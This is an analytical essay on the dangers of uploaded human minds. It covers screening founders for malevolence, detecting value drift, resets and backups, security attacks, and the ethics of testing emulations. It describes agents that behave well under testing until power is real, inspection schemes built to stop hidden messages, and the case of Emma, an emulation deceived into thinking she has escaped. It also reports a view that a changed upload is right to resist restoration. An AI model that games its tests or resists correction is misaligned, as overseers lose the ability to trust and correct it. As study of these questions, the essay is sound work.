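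Bostrom thinks individual choice would not be enough to preserve a good life, even if most uploads wanted to preserve it. The more productive types might steal from the others or influence the law in their own favour. Uploads might also gradually lose their attachment to that life, or each might rely on everyone else to preserve it.

Regular resets to a saved state would stop members of a group from drifting, but would not stop one group from outcompeting another. Competition could also undermine a tax, because a country that imposed one alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and might eventually have to abandon it. Bostrom therefore thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control selection for long. Examples include a democratic world government, a stable alliance of states or a dictatorship. Shulman suggests that rival states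 could create a singleton by treaty, and enforce the treaty with inspection teams made up of copies that each side trusts.

Bostrom accepts that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. A singleton created early would protect whatever values its founders had at the time, including any cruelty or undetected faults. If the founders waited, competition might change the population first. With one round of copying a day and a 5% advantage, a trait that began in 1% of uploads would reach a majority in about three months. Shulman advises choosing and testing the first uploads carefully, and encouraging them to be benevolent, before the competition begins.

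## Which risk can be detected, prevented and undone

Shulman's advice to test the first uploads before competition begins is useful only if the tests work. A malevolent founder has a strong reason to defeat them, while one whose values changed by accident does not, but may not know there is anything to report.

### Detecting people who hide their character

Existing tests of dark traits are mostly interviews and questionnaires, and Althaus and Baumann point out that a clever person can pass them by lying. The tests also look for the wrong people, since according to *Reimagining malevolence* they pick out the most visibly harmful ones, partly because many tests count impulsiveness as a sign of psychopathy. Interviews with a candidate's former colleagues are harder to cheat than a questionnaire, but a charming candidate may have won those colleagues over years ago, or could bribe some of them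 to lie. For top-secret clearances, investigators interview former spouses and neighbours and read psychiatric records. Althaus and Baumann think people accept such intrusion when the stakes are high enough, as they would be for the first uploads.

People who want to screen for malice most want a test that nobody can game. Electrodes or a brain scanner might show whether someone feels pleasure, or no distress, while watching a person or an animal in pain. Developing such a test would require a lot of new neuroscience. Researchers would also have to calibrate it on diagnosed psychopaths, although the most dangerous people have probably never been diagnosed. And it would judge people by their reactions rather than their actions, so a surgeon who has learned to stay calm at the sight of blood might fail.

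Althaus and Baumann think a test could also have made it common knowledge, before Hitler, Stalin and Mao had power, that they were malevolent. Many people suspected this, but without objective evidence the accusation was easy to dismiss as slander, and anyone who made it risked reprisals. The test would have needed widespread trust in its accuracy, and any candidate who failed would try to destroy that trust.

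Uploads would be easier to test than biological people. Shulman suggests putting copies into staged situations and observing their software directly. Testers could give each staged temptation to a fresh copy with no memory of the others, whereas a biological candidate who sees through one will be on guard for the next. But this testing can begin only after the scan has destroyed the candidate's brain. A careful schemer who knew about the practice beforehand might treat every tempting opportunity as a test and behave well until sure that the power on offer was real.

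An interviewer who looks for insincerity could pass some very dangerous people, because malevolent people are sometimes sincere. *What is malevolence?*, a follow-up to Althaus and Baumann's work, cites evidence that people have at least partial insight into their own dark traits, but notes that narcissists often believe their own flattering stories. The cult leader Amy Carlson usually believed that she was a deity, though she admitted at least twice that she was not, once in tears in front of her followers. Dark traits can also coexist with real moral convictions. Stalin repeatedly risked his life for communism before he had power, and Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons.

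### Screening 10,000 candidates

Suppose 10,000 people apply to become founders and 1% of them are malevolent. A test catches 90% of the malevolent applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. It rejects 90 malevolent people and 495 others, and passes 10 malevolent people and 9,405 others. If skilled concealment cuts the detection rate to 30%, 70 malevolent people pass. The bottom row of the table assumes that the project draws 100 founders at random from those who pass.

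| | No test | Test catches 90% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent people who pass | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Decent people rejected | 0 | 495 | 495 |
| Malevolent share of those who pass | 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Innocent share of those rejected | – | 85% | 94% |
| Chance of at least one malevolent person among 100 founders | 63% | 10% | 52% |

The better test is clearly worth having, but the weaker one hardly protects a project that a single malevolent founder could ruin. The 70 who pass the weaker test are also the best liars of the original hundred, so they may be more dangerous than the 30 it caught.

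Governments have faced the same problem with lie detectors. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002), a statement for a committee that reviewed the evidence for the US Department of Energy, describes a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would fail about 1,600 people, nearly all of them innocent. If the test were lenient enough to fail only about 40 people, eight of the spies would pass. The committee considered neither result acceptable.

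The committee's full report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), explains that the rarity of spies matters more than the accuracy of the test. Its accuracy index runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. If one employee in 1,000 is a serious threat, a test with an index of 0.90 that catches 80% of them will accuse about 200 innocent people for each real threat it catches. According to the report, lie detectors are very unlikely to reach 0.90 in practice. If scores follow bell curves, the test that catches 90% of malevolent candidates would have an index of about 0.98, and the one that catches 30% would have an index of about 0.79. The pessimistic column is therefore more realistic for tests like those in use today.

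Unlike a spy agency, a founder project could reject half of its decent applicants, because it needs only 100 founders from a pool of 10,000. On the same bell curves, the better test would then miss fewer than 0.2% of malevolent applicants, and the chance that any became founders would fall to about 0.3%. With the weaker test, about 13 of the 100 malevolent applicants would still pass, and the chance would be 23%. Strictness therefore helps a lot if the test is good, but only moderately if people can fool it. A programme that offered enhancement to everyone could not be so strict, because wrongly rejecting even 5% of a billion people would exclude 50 million.

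A second test would help only if it had different weaknesses from the first. If each test caught 90% of malevolent applicants and their errors were independent, one malevolent applicant in 100 would pass both. But if the same ten skilled liars could fool both tests, the second would catch nobody new and would reject several hundred additional decent people.

### Detecting a change that nobody feels

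Someone who lost their concern for others in a bad scan would pass a lie detector, because they would be telling the truth when they said they felt fine. Detecting the change requires comparing the person with an earlier version. This comparison cannot reveal lifelong malevolence, which the earlier version also had, but a good character test after the scan could detect callousness from either source.

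With uploads, the comparison could be a controlled experiment. Before a new edit, engineers could save the upload, make two groups of copies, edit one group and give both the same range of moral choices. The unedited group would show how much copies differ through experience alone. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a change half as large as the normal spread between copies takes about 64 copies in each group. At the running costs estimated earlier, $20,000 to $80,000 per upload an hour, that is roughly $2.6 million to $10 million an hour. Detecting a change one tenth as large as the spread would take about 1,600 copies in each group and cost 25 times as much. Even careful engineers might therefore catch a serious fault but miss the small changes that accumulate into drift.

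The first upload of each person is harder to check because there is no earlier program to compare it with. The project could test the volunteer many times before the scan, then see whether the upload answers the same way. It would have to test behaviour under temptation as well as opinions, since an upload might remember the volunteer's answers about kindness and repeat them without caring.

Researchers need to find a shared fault only once. If an error in the simulated neurons weakens everyone's empathy, a thorough study of one upload could reveal it before anyone scans the other 99. Studying a malevolent founder just as thoroughly would not show whether any of the others were malevolent.

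Engineers could lose this advantage by adjusting an upload until it passes. Suppose that early in a project 90% of the possible settings damage a person's values, and that a test catches 90% of the damaged uploads and passes all the sound ones. Of 100 settings, 9 damaged and 10 sound ones would pass, so nearly half of the passing uploads would be faulty. In the screening example, few malevolent people remained because they were rare to begin with. Engineers would do better to set some tests aside and never adjust the upload to pass them.

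### Deterring malice and preventing accidents

Each safeguard against accidents removes a share of the danger, and a fault that engineers have corrected stays corrected until they change the design. Malevolent people, however, look for whatever the safeguards have missed. If a building has ten unlocked doors and the owner locks nine, most people who might have wandered in by mistake will stay out, but a burglar will use the tenth. Malevolent people can also wait. A founder, for example, might behave well until the people running the tests have lost their authority.

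Malevolent people want things, so threats and rewards can influence them. Fienberg reports indirect evidence that lie detectors deter people from breaking security rules, but only while people believe the machines work. The National Research Council says even a lenient test may deter people, especially if they don't know exactly how lenient it is. Deterrence probably works best on cold, calculating people. Studies cited by Althaus and Baumann link psychopathy to extreme risk-taking, so a psychopath might ignore a penalty that would stop a more patient malevolent person.

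The law can deter the carelessness that lets a scanning fault go undetected, though not the fault itself. If a firm had to pay for the harm its damaged uploads caused, it would have a reason to test them properly. Liability would work less well if the harm was so great that no firm could pay, or if the damaged uploads had taken over the courts.

Fienberg also warns that trusting a weak test can be dangerous, because officials may neglect other precautions. A project that had screened all its founders might stop watching them, which would be a serious mistake in the weaker version of the screening example.

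### Selecting against the extremes

For genetically enhanced children, Althaus and Baumann propose screening embryos instead of adults. They do not advocate enhancement, but think any enhancement should include selection against malevolence. They would reject only embryos with extreme genetic scores for dark traits, such as those above the 99th percentile, which would preserve most of the population's variety. Dark traits share many of their genetic causes, so selecting against one should tend to reduce the others. Althaus and Baumann also suggest that sperm banks could assess donors for these traits.

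Rejecting the top 1% of scores would have little effect on the average, as Althaus and Baumann intend, but with weak scores it would also have little effect on the extremes. Suppose a score explained 12% of the variation in a dark trait, about as much as existing scores explain for IQ. Among people more than three standard deviations above average in the trait, only about one in ten would have scored in the top 1% and been rejected. If the score explained 3% of the variation, it would have been about one in 27. Althaus and Baumann say genetic studies of personality are still fairly weak, and they want larger ones before powerful enhancement arrives.

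A stronger programme would have other drawbacks. People who trust everyone are easy to exploit, and some narcissism may help an entrepreneur or a politician. Althaus and Baumann think that moving the average of a personality trait by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good. A population with no ruthless members might also have nobody prepared to resist a ruthless outsider.

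Althaus and Baumann worry most about who would run the selection. A government could describe all rebelliousness as "antisocial tendencies" and select against it, which might make a totalitarian state much more secure. Tests for adults have a similar problem, since a ruler could declare that opponents had failed. A very accurate test would limit false accusations if independent scientists could repeat it, but it would also let a tyrant find callous people to run the prisons. Althaus and Baumann conclude that campaigning publicly for genetic selection against malevolence would be premature. They are more comfortable with research on better tests, though they acknowledge it may be unfair to judge people by traits they did not choose.

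### Attacks on other people's minds

Screening founders does not stop an outsider from corrupting them later. Brain implants already raise this concern. *Cyberattacks on Miniature Brain Implants to Disrupt Spontaneous Neural Signaling* (2020) warns that attackers could reprogram devices that stimulate the brain, and that an attack meant only to cause harm would not need to be sophisticated. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) warns that if millions of people used the same device, one breach could let an attacker manipulate or impair all of them at once.

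If all the founders run on the same software, and one attacker has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in it and uses that flaw to make them obedient, there is a 1% chance of losing every founder at once, just as with an accidental fault. This weakens an argument for treating malice as a problem of isolated individuals, which is that independently malevolent founders would hardly ever form a majority.

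An upload is more exposed than someone with an implant, because the program is the whole person. Someone who stole a copy could try to persuade it to reveal a password, then restart it after each failure with no memory of the attempt. If each new approach had a 1% chance of success, the thief would have about a 95% chance of getting the password within 300 attempts. The original might never know this had happened.

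Computer security may therefore matter as much as anybody's character. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners of computing power could keep control of it, but more likely to destabilise world politics if it were easy to steal. A thief could run many copies of an upload on stolen processors. They also argue that publishing the technology makes it safer if the computers that run uploads can be made secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour open science and open-source software. Openness would also help with accidents, because outside experts could look for mistakes that a hurried project had missed.

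Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, has much less confidence in uploads. In *3. Uploading*, he argues that having human values is different from caring about other people's values. Stalin had human desires, but they did not benefit Russia's citizens. Ordinary laws restrain people of ordinary ability, but mind control, torture and thought police would be more effective in a virtual world than they are now. An upload enhanced to an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against someone like Stalin enhanced to 10,000. Dearnaley rejects the hope that virtual palaces would satisfy dictators, who also want security, admiration and obedience, and who have made too many enemies to retire safely.

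His solution is an outside legal system run by an aligned superintelligent AI, at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload. Without this, he would ban most of the advantages uploads have, or allow them only under conditions such as close supervision, loss of mental privacy or compulsory changes that make the upload care more about others. He would also give each scanned person one vote to share among all their copies, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

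Strong law enforcement can work even when nobody knows why someone became dangerous. The police can stop a founder from seizing a power station whether the cause is malice or a scanning fault. But Dearnaley's version requires a superintelligence that people can trust with absolute power, and he considers building one a very hard problem. Until somebody solves it, the enforcers would have to be people or uploads, who could be malevolent or faulty themselves. Sharing votes between copies is also limited, since it stops one bad founder from outvoting 99 good ones but does not help if all 100 have the same fault.

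### Restoring an earlier version

An accident to an upload may be reversible, which is the main reason to fear accidents less in uploads than in biological people. If an edit makes an upload callous, others could stop the program and start the copy they saved the day before. Surgeons can't restore a biological brain to an earlier state. Stopping a drug sometimes ends its effects, as it did for many Parkinson's patients, but an adult who developed from a badly chosen embryo has no unaffected earlier state to return to.

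What engineers can repair depends on where the fault came from:

- If an edit caused it, the saved copy from before the edit is sound.
- If the rules for simulating neurons are wrong, every saved copy of that upload has the same fault. But the original scan may still be good, so engineers could correct the rules and start again from the scan. The new upload would remember nothing that happened after the scan.
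- If the scan failed to record something that the person's values depended on, and the scan destroyed the brain, the information is gone. Engineers could only guess at it.

Restoring a backup would not cure someone who was malevolent before being uploaded, because even the earliest copy would be malevolent. Althaus and Baumann know of no established treatment for malevolence. *What is malevolence?* cites a study in which even people with relatively strong dark traits did not much like those traits, so some malevolent uploads might volunteer for changes that no therapist can now offer. Those who approve of their cruelty would have to be contained.

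Restoration also erases more the longer a fault goes unnoticed. For an upload running at a thousand times human speed, going back to last week's copy would erase about 19 years of memories, friendships and work. It would not undo anything the upload had done in the meantime. Restoring a founder who had already released an engineered disease would correct the founder's values but would not remove the disease.

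The changed upload might also refuse to be replaced by an earlier copy, since it has its own plans and may see nothing wrong with itself. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports that some supporters of emulation regard any branch as a distinct person from the moment it splits off, so that ending it would be death. On that view, restoring Monday's copy on Friday kills the person who lived from Monday to Friday, and these supporters would say the upload was right to resist.

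Founders could be asked to agree to restoration before the scan, but the agreement might not bind their emulations. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation would have to honour a contract that the original human signed, and whether the researchers could ethically terminate one that stopped cooperating. Its criteria for choosing whom to upload first include suitable age, no brain injury, no mental disorder and a good knowledge of AI research. A manipulative volunteer could meet all of these criteria, sign the contract and later deny that it applied.

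One compromise is to pause the changed upload without deleting it, and to run the earlier copy while a court decides between them. This avoids an irreversible decision, and the court could hear from both versions. It would not satisfy the changed upload, which would lose its freedom, perhaps permanently. It also works only if somebody else controls the computer and the backup, and a founder powerful enough to be very dangerous would probably control both.

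### Safeguards that get in each other's way

Many measures that reduce one danger leave the other untouched or make it worse.

| Safeguard | Malevolent founders | Accidental change | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening before the scan | Keeps out those who cannot hide | No effect on faults that arise later | Rulers could misuse the test |
| Regular resets to a saved copy | Preserves their character | Stops drift but keeps any fault in the copy | Whoever picks the copy fixes everyone's values |
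| Minds that others can edit | Makes treatment possible, perhaps by force | Makes repair possible | Attackers could use the same access |
| Minds that nobody can edit | Protects them from treatment | Prevents both bad edits and repairs | Mistakes become permanent |
| Published software | Shows them where to attack | Lets outsiders find faults | Anyone can run uploads in secret |

Resets are the clearest example. The blog Cold Takes points out that whoever sets up a virtual environment could have long-lasting control over the community of digital people inside, for instance by building in software to reset it. Such software would protect decent members from value drift, but it would also prevent cruel or damaged ones from ever improving.

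Whether to lock founders' values depends on how often bad founders recover. Suppose 1% are bad at the start, and locking everyone's values would keep the share there. If values stay free to change, and each year 0.1% of the good founders turn bad and 1% of the bad ones recover, about 9% would be bad in the long run, so locking values would be better. But if 20% of the bad ones recovered each year, only about 0.5% would be bad in the long run, and locking values would leave twice as many bad. Dark traits are fairly stable over a lifetime, so recovery from lifelong malevolence may be rare. Recovery from accidental corruption might be much more common, provided that the fault has not destroyed whatever the person needs to recover.

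Editing presents a similar choice. Outside access that let engineers repair 90% of accidents but gave attackers a 2% chance of corrupting a founder would prevent more corruption than it caused only if the chance of an accident were above about 2.2%. A project could reduce the danger from attackers by requiring the upload, a court and whoever keeps the backup to approve every edit separately. If an attacker had an independent 1% chance of subverting each of them, the chance of subverting all three would be one in a million. But if each independently approved a necessary repair 90% of the time, all three would approve it only 73% of the time, and the upload is the most likely to object.

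Inspection conflicts with privacy and security, because inspectors who can look for faults can also steal secrets. To prevent theft, Shulman proposes treaty inspectors who could send only short, public messages, so that they could not hide codes in them, and who would regularly revert to a saved state and forget what they had seen. A similar team could examine founders' minds for signs of tampering. But because they forget, these inspectors would miss slow drift, which shows up only when somebody compares this year's results with last year's. To detect drift, they would have to leave a record, which somebody else could steal.

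Timing also involves trade-offs. Eckersley and Sandberg think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more uploads at the beginning, though they consider this a weaker prediction than their others. A larger first population would make it harder for one malevolent founder to dominate, but those people would be running on poorly understood rules, where Benson-Tilsen expects the errors in values to be worst. Eckersley and Sandberg are more confident that emulation is safer if it comes sooner, while processors are slower and its effects would be more gradual. That would give people more time to respond to either danger, but less time to develop good tests beforehand.

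### What it is permissible to do to an upload

Most of these safeguards would be serious wrongs if used on an innocent biological person. Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* with a story about Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure she is safe, the company tricks her into thinking she has escaped, gives her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and watches what she does. After each bad choice, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. This stage of testing lasts about ten million years for Emma and just under two years for the company.

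Bradley and Saad list ten ways Emma is plausibly wronged: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Several of these correspond to precautions against bad founders. Staged temptations rely on deception, reading an upload's thoughts is surveillance, compulsory editing is brainwashing, and limiting self-improvement is stunting. Bradley and Saad think the company had to justify what it did even if it wasn't certain that Emma was conscious, because a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a human's is enough to require a justification.

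They also doubt that the usual remedies would be enough. Keeping backups might avoid some wrongful destruction, but it creates more people whom somebody will eventually have to run, store or delete. Giving Emma a great deal of pleasure afterwards would not cancel the wrong, just as giving a colleague a pay rise does not entitle you to punch them. Her consent would count for little if the company had engineered it, and she could not give informed consent to tests that depend on deceiving her. The company could hardly plead self-defence, since it created the danger. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay such systems until these problems are resolved, but do not claim that ethical treatment is impossible.

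Unlike Emma, who never existed as a biological person, a founder who volunteers for uploading could consent beforehand. The volunteer could learn about the tests, accept that some would involve deception, and choose which changes others may reverse. People already consent to medical trials in which nobody tells them whether they are getting the real drug. This meets the objection about engineered consent, because the volunteer agrees before anyone has altered their mind. It is still unclear whether the agreement binds thousands of test copies, each of which may badly want to go on living.

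Advance consent makes it much easier to justify repairing an accident than curing malice. If someone wanted to remain kind and a fault removed all empathy from their upload, they have a strong claim to have it corrected, much as a patient might ask in advance for treatment if an illness took away their judgement. A sadist whose upload is exactly as he intended has made no such request. Forcing empathy on him would be an attack on his mind by most of the standards that make the first case a repair. Millidge noted that the options for dangerous enhanced people are execution, permanent imprisonment or brainwashing. The options for a malevolent upload are not much better.

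A commenter on *3. Uploading* would accept editing, monitoring and controlling an upload if humanity's survival depended on it, but admits that the idea is dystopian. Bradley and Saad are wary of such arguments because people have committed many atrocities against outsiders for the supposed good of their own group. They also note that if every company mistreats its emulations for fear that a less ethical rival will win, that fear helps create the race. Their objection is strongest for people who have done nothing yet. They suggest that destroying an upload because of what it might do is like assassinating an innocent scientist whose abilities could cause a catastrophe.

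Milder measures need much less justification. Someone rejected as a founder remains as free as everyone else, even if the test was wrong. *What is malevolence?* argues that we can treat people with dark traits compassionately and still refuse them power or remove them from it. It adds that demonising them makes them harder to detect, because people become more reluctant to admit to such traits or suspect them in a friend. These measures work while others still have the authority to refuse. That probably means acting against a malevolent founder before the scan, on the evidence of an imperfect test. After an accident, there may be another chance to act if someone other than the founder has kept a sound copy and can run it.
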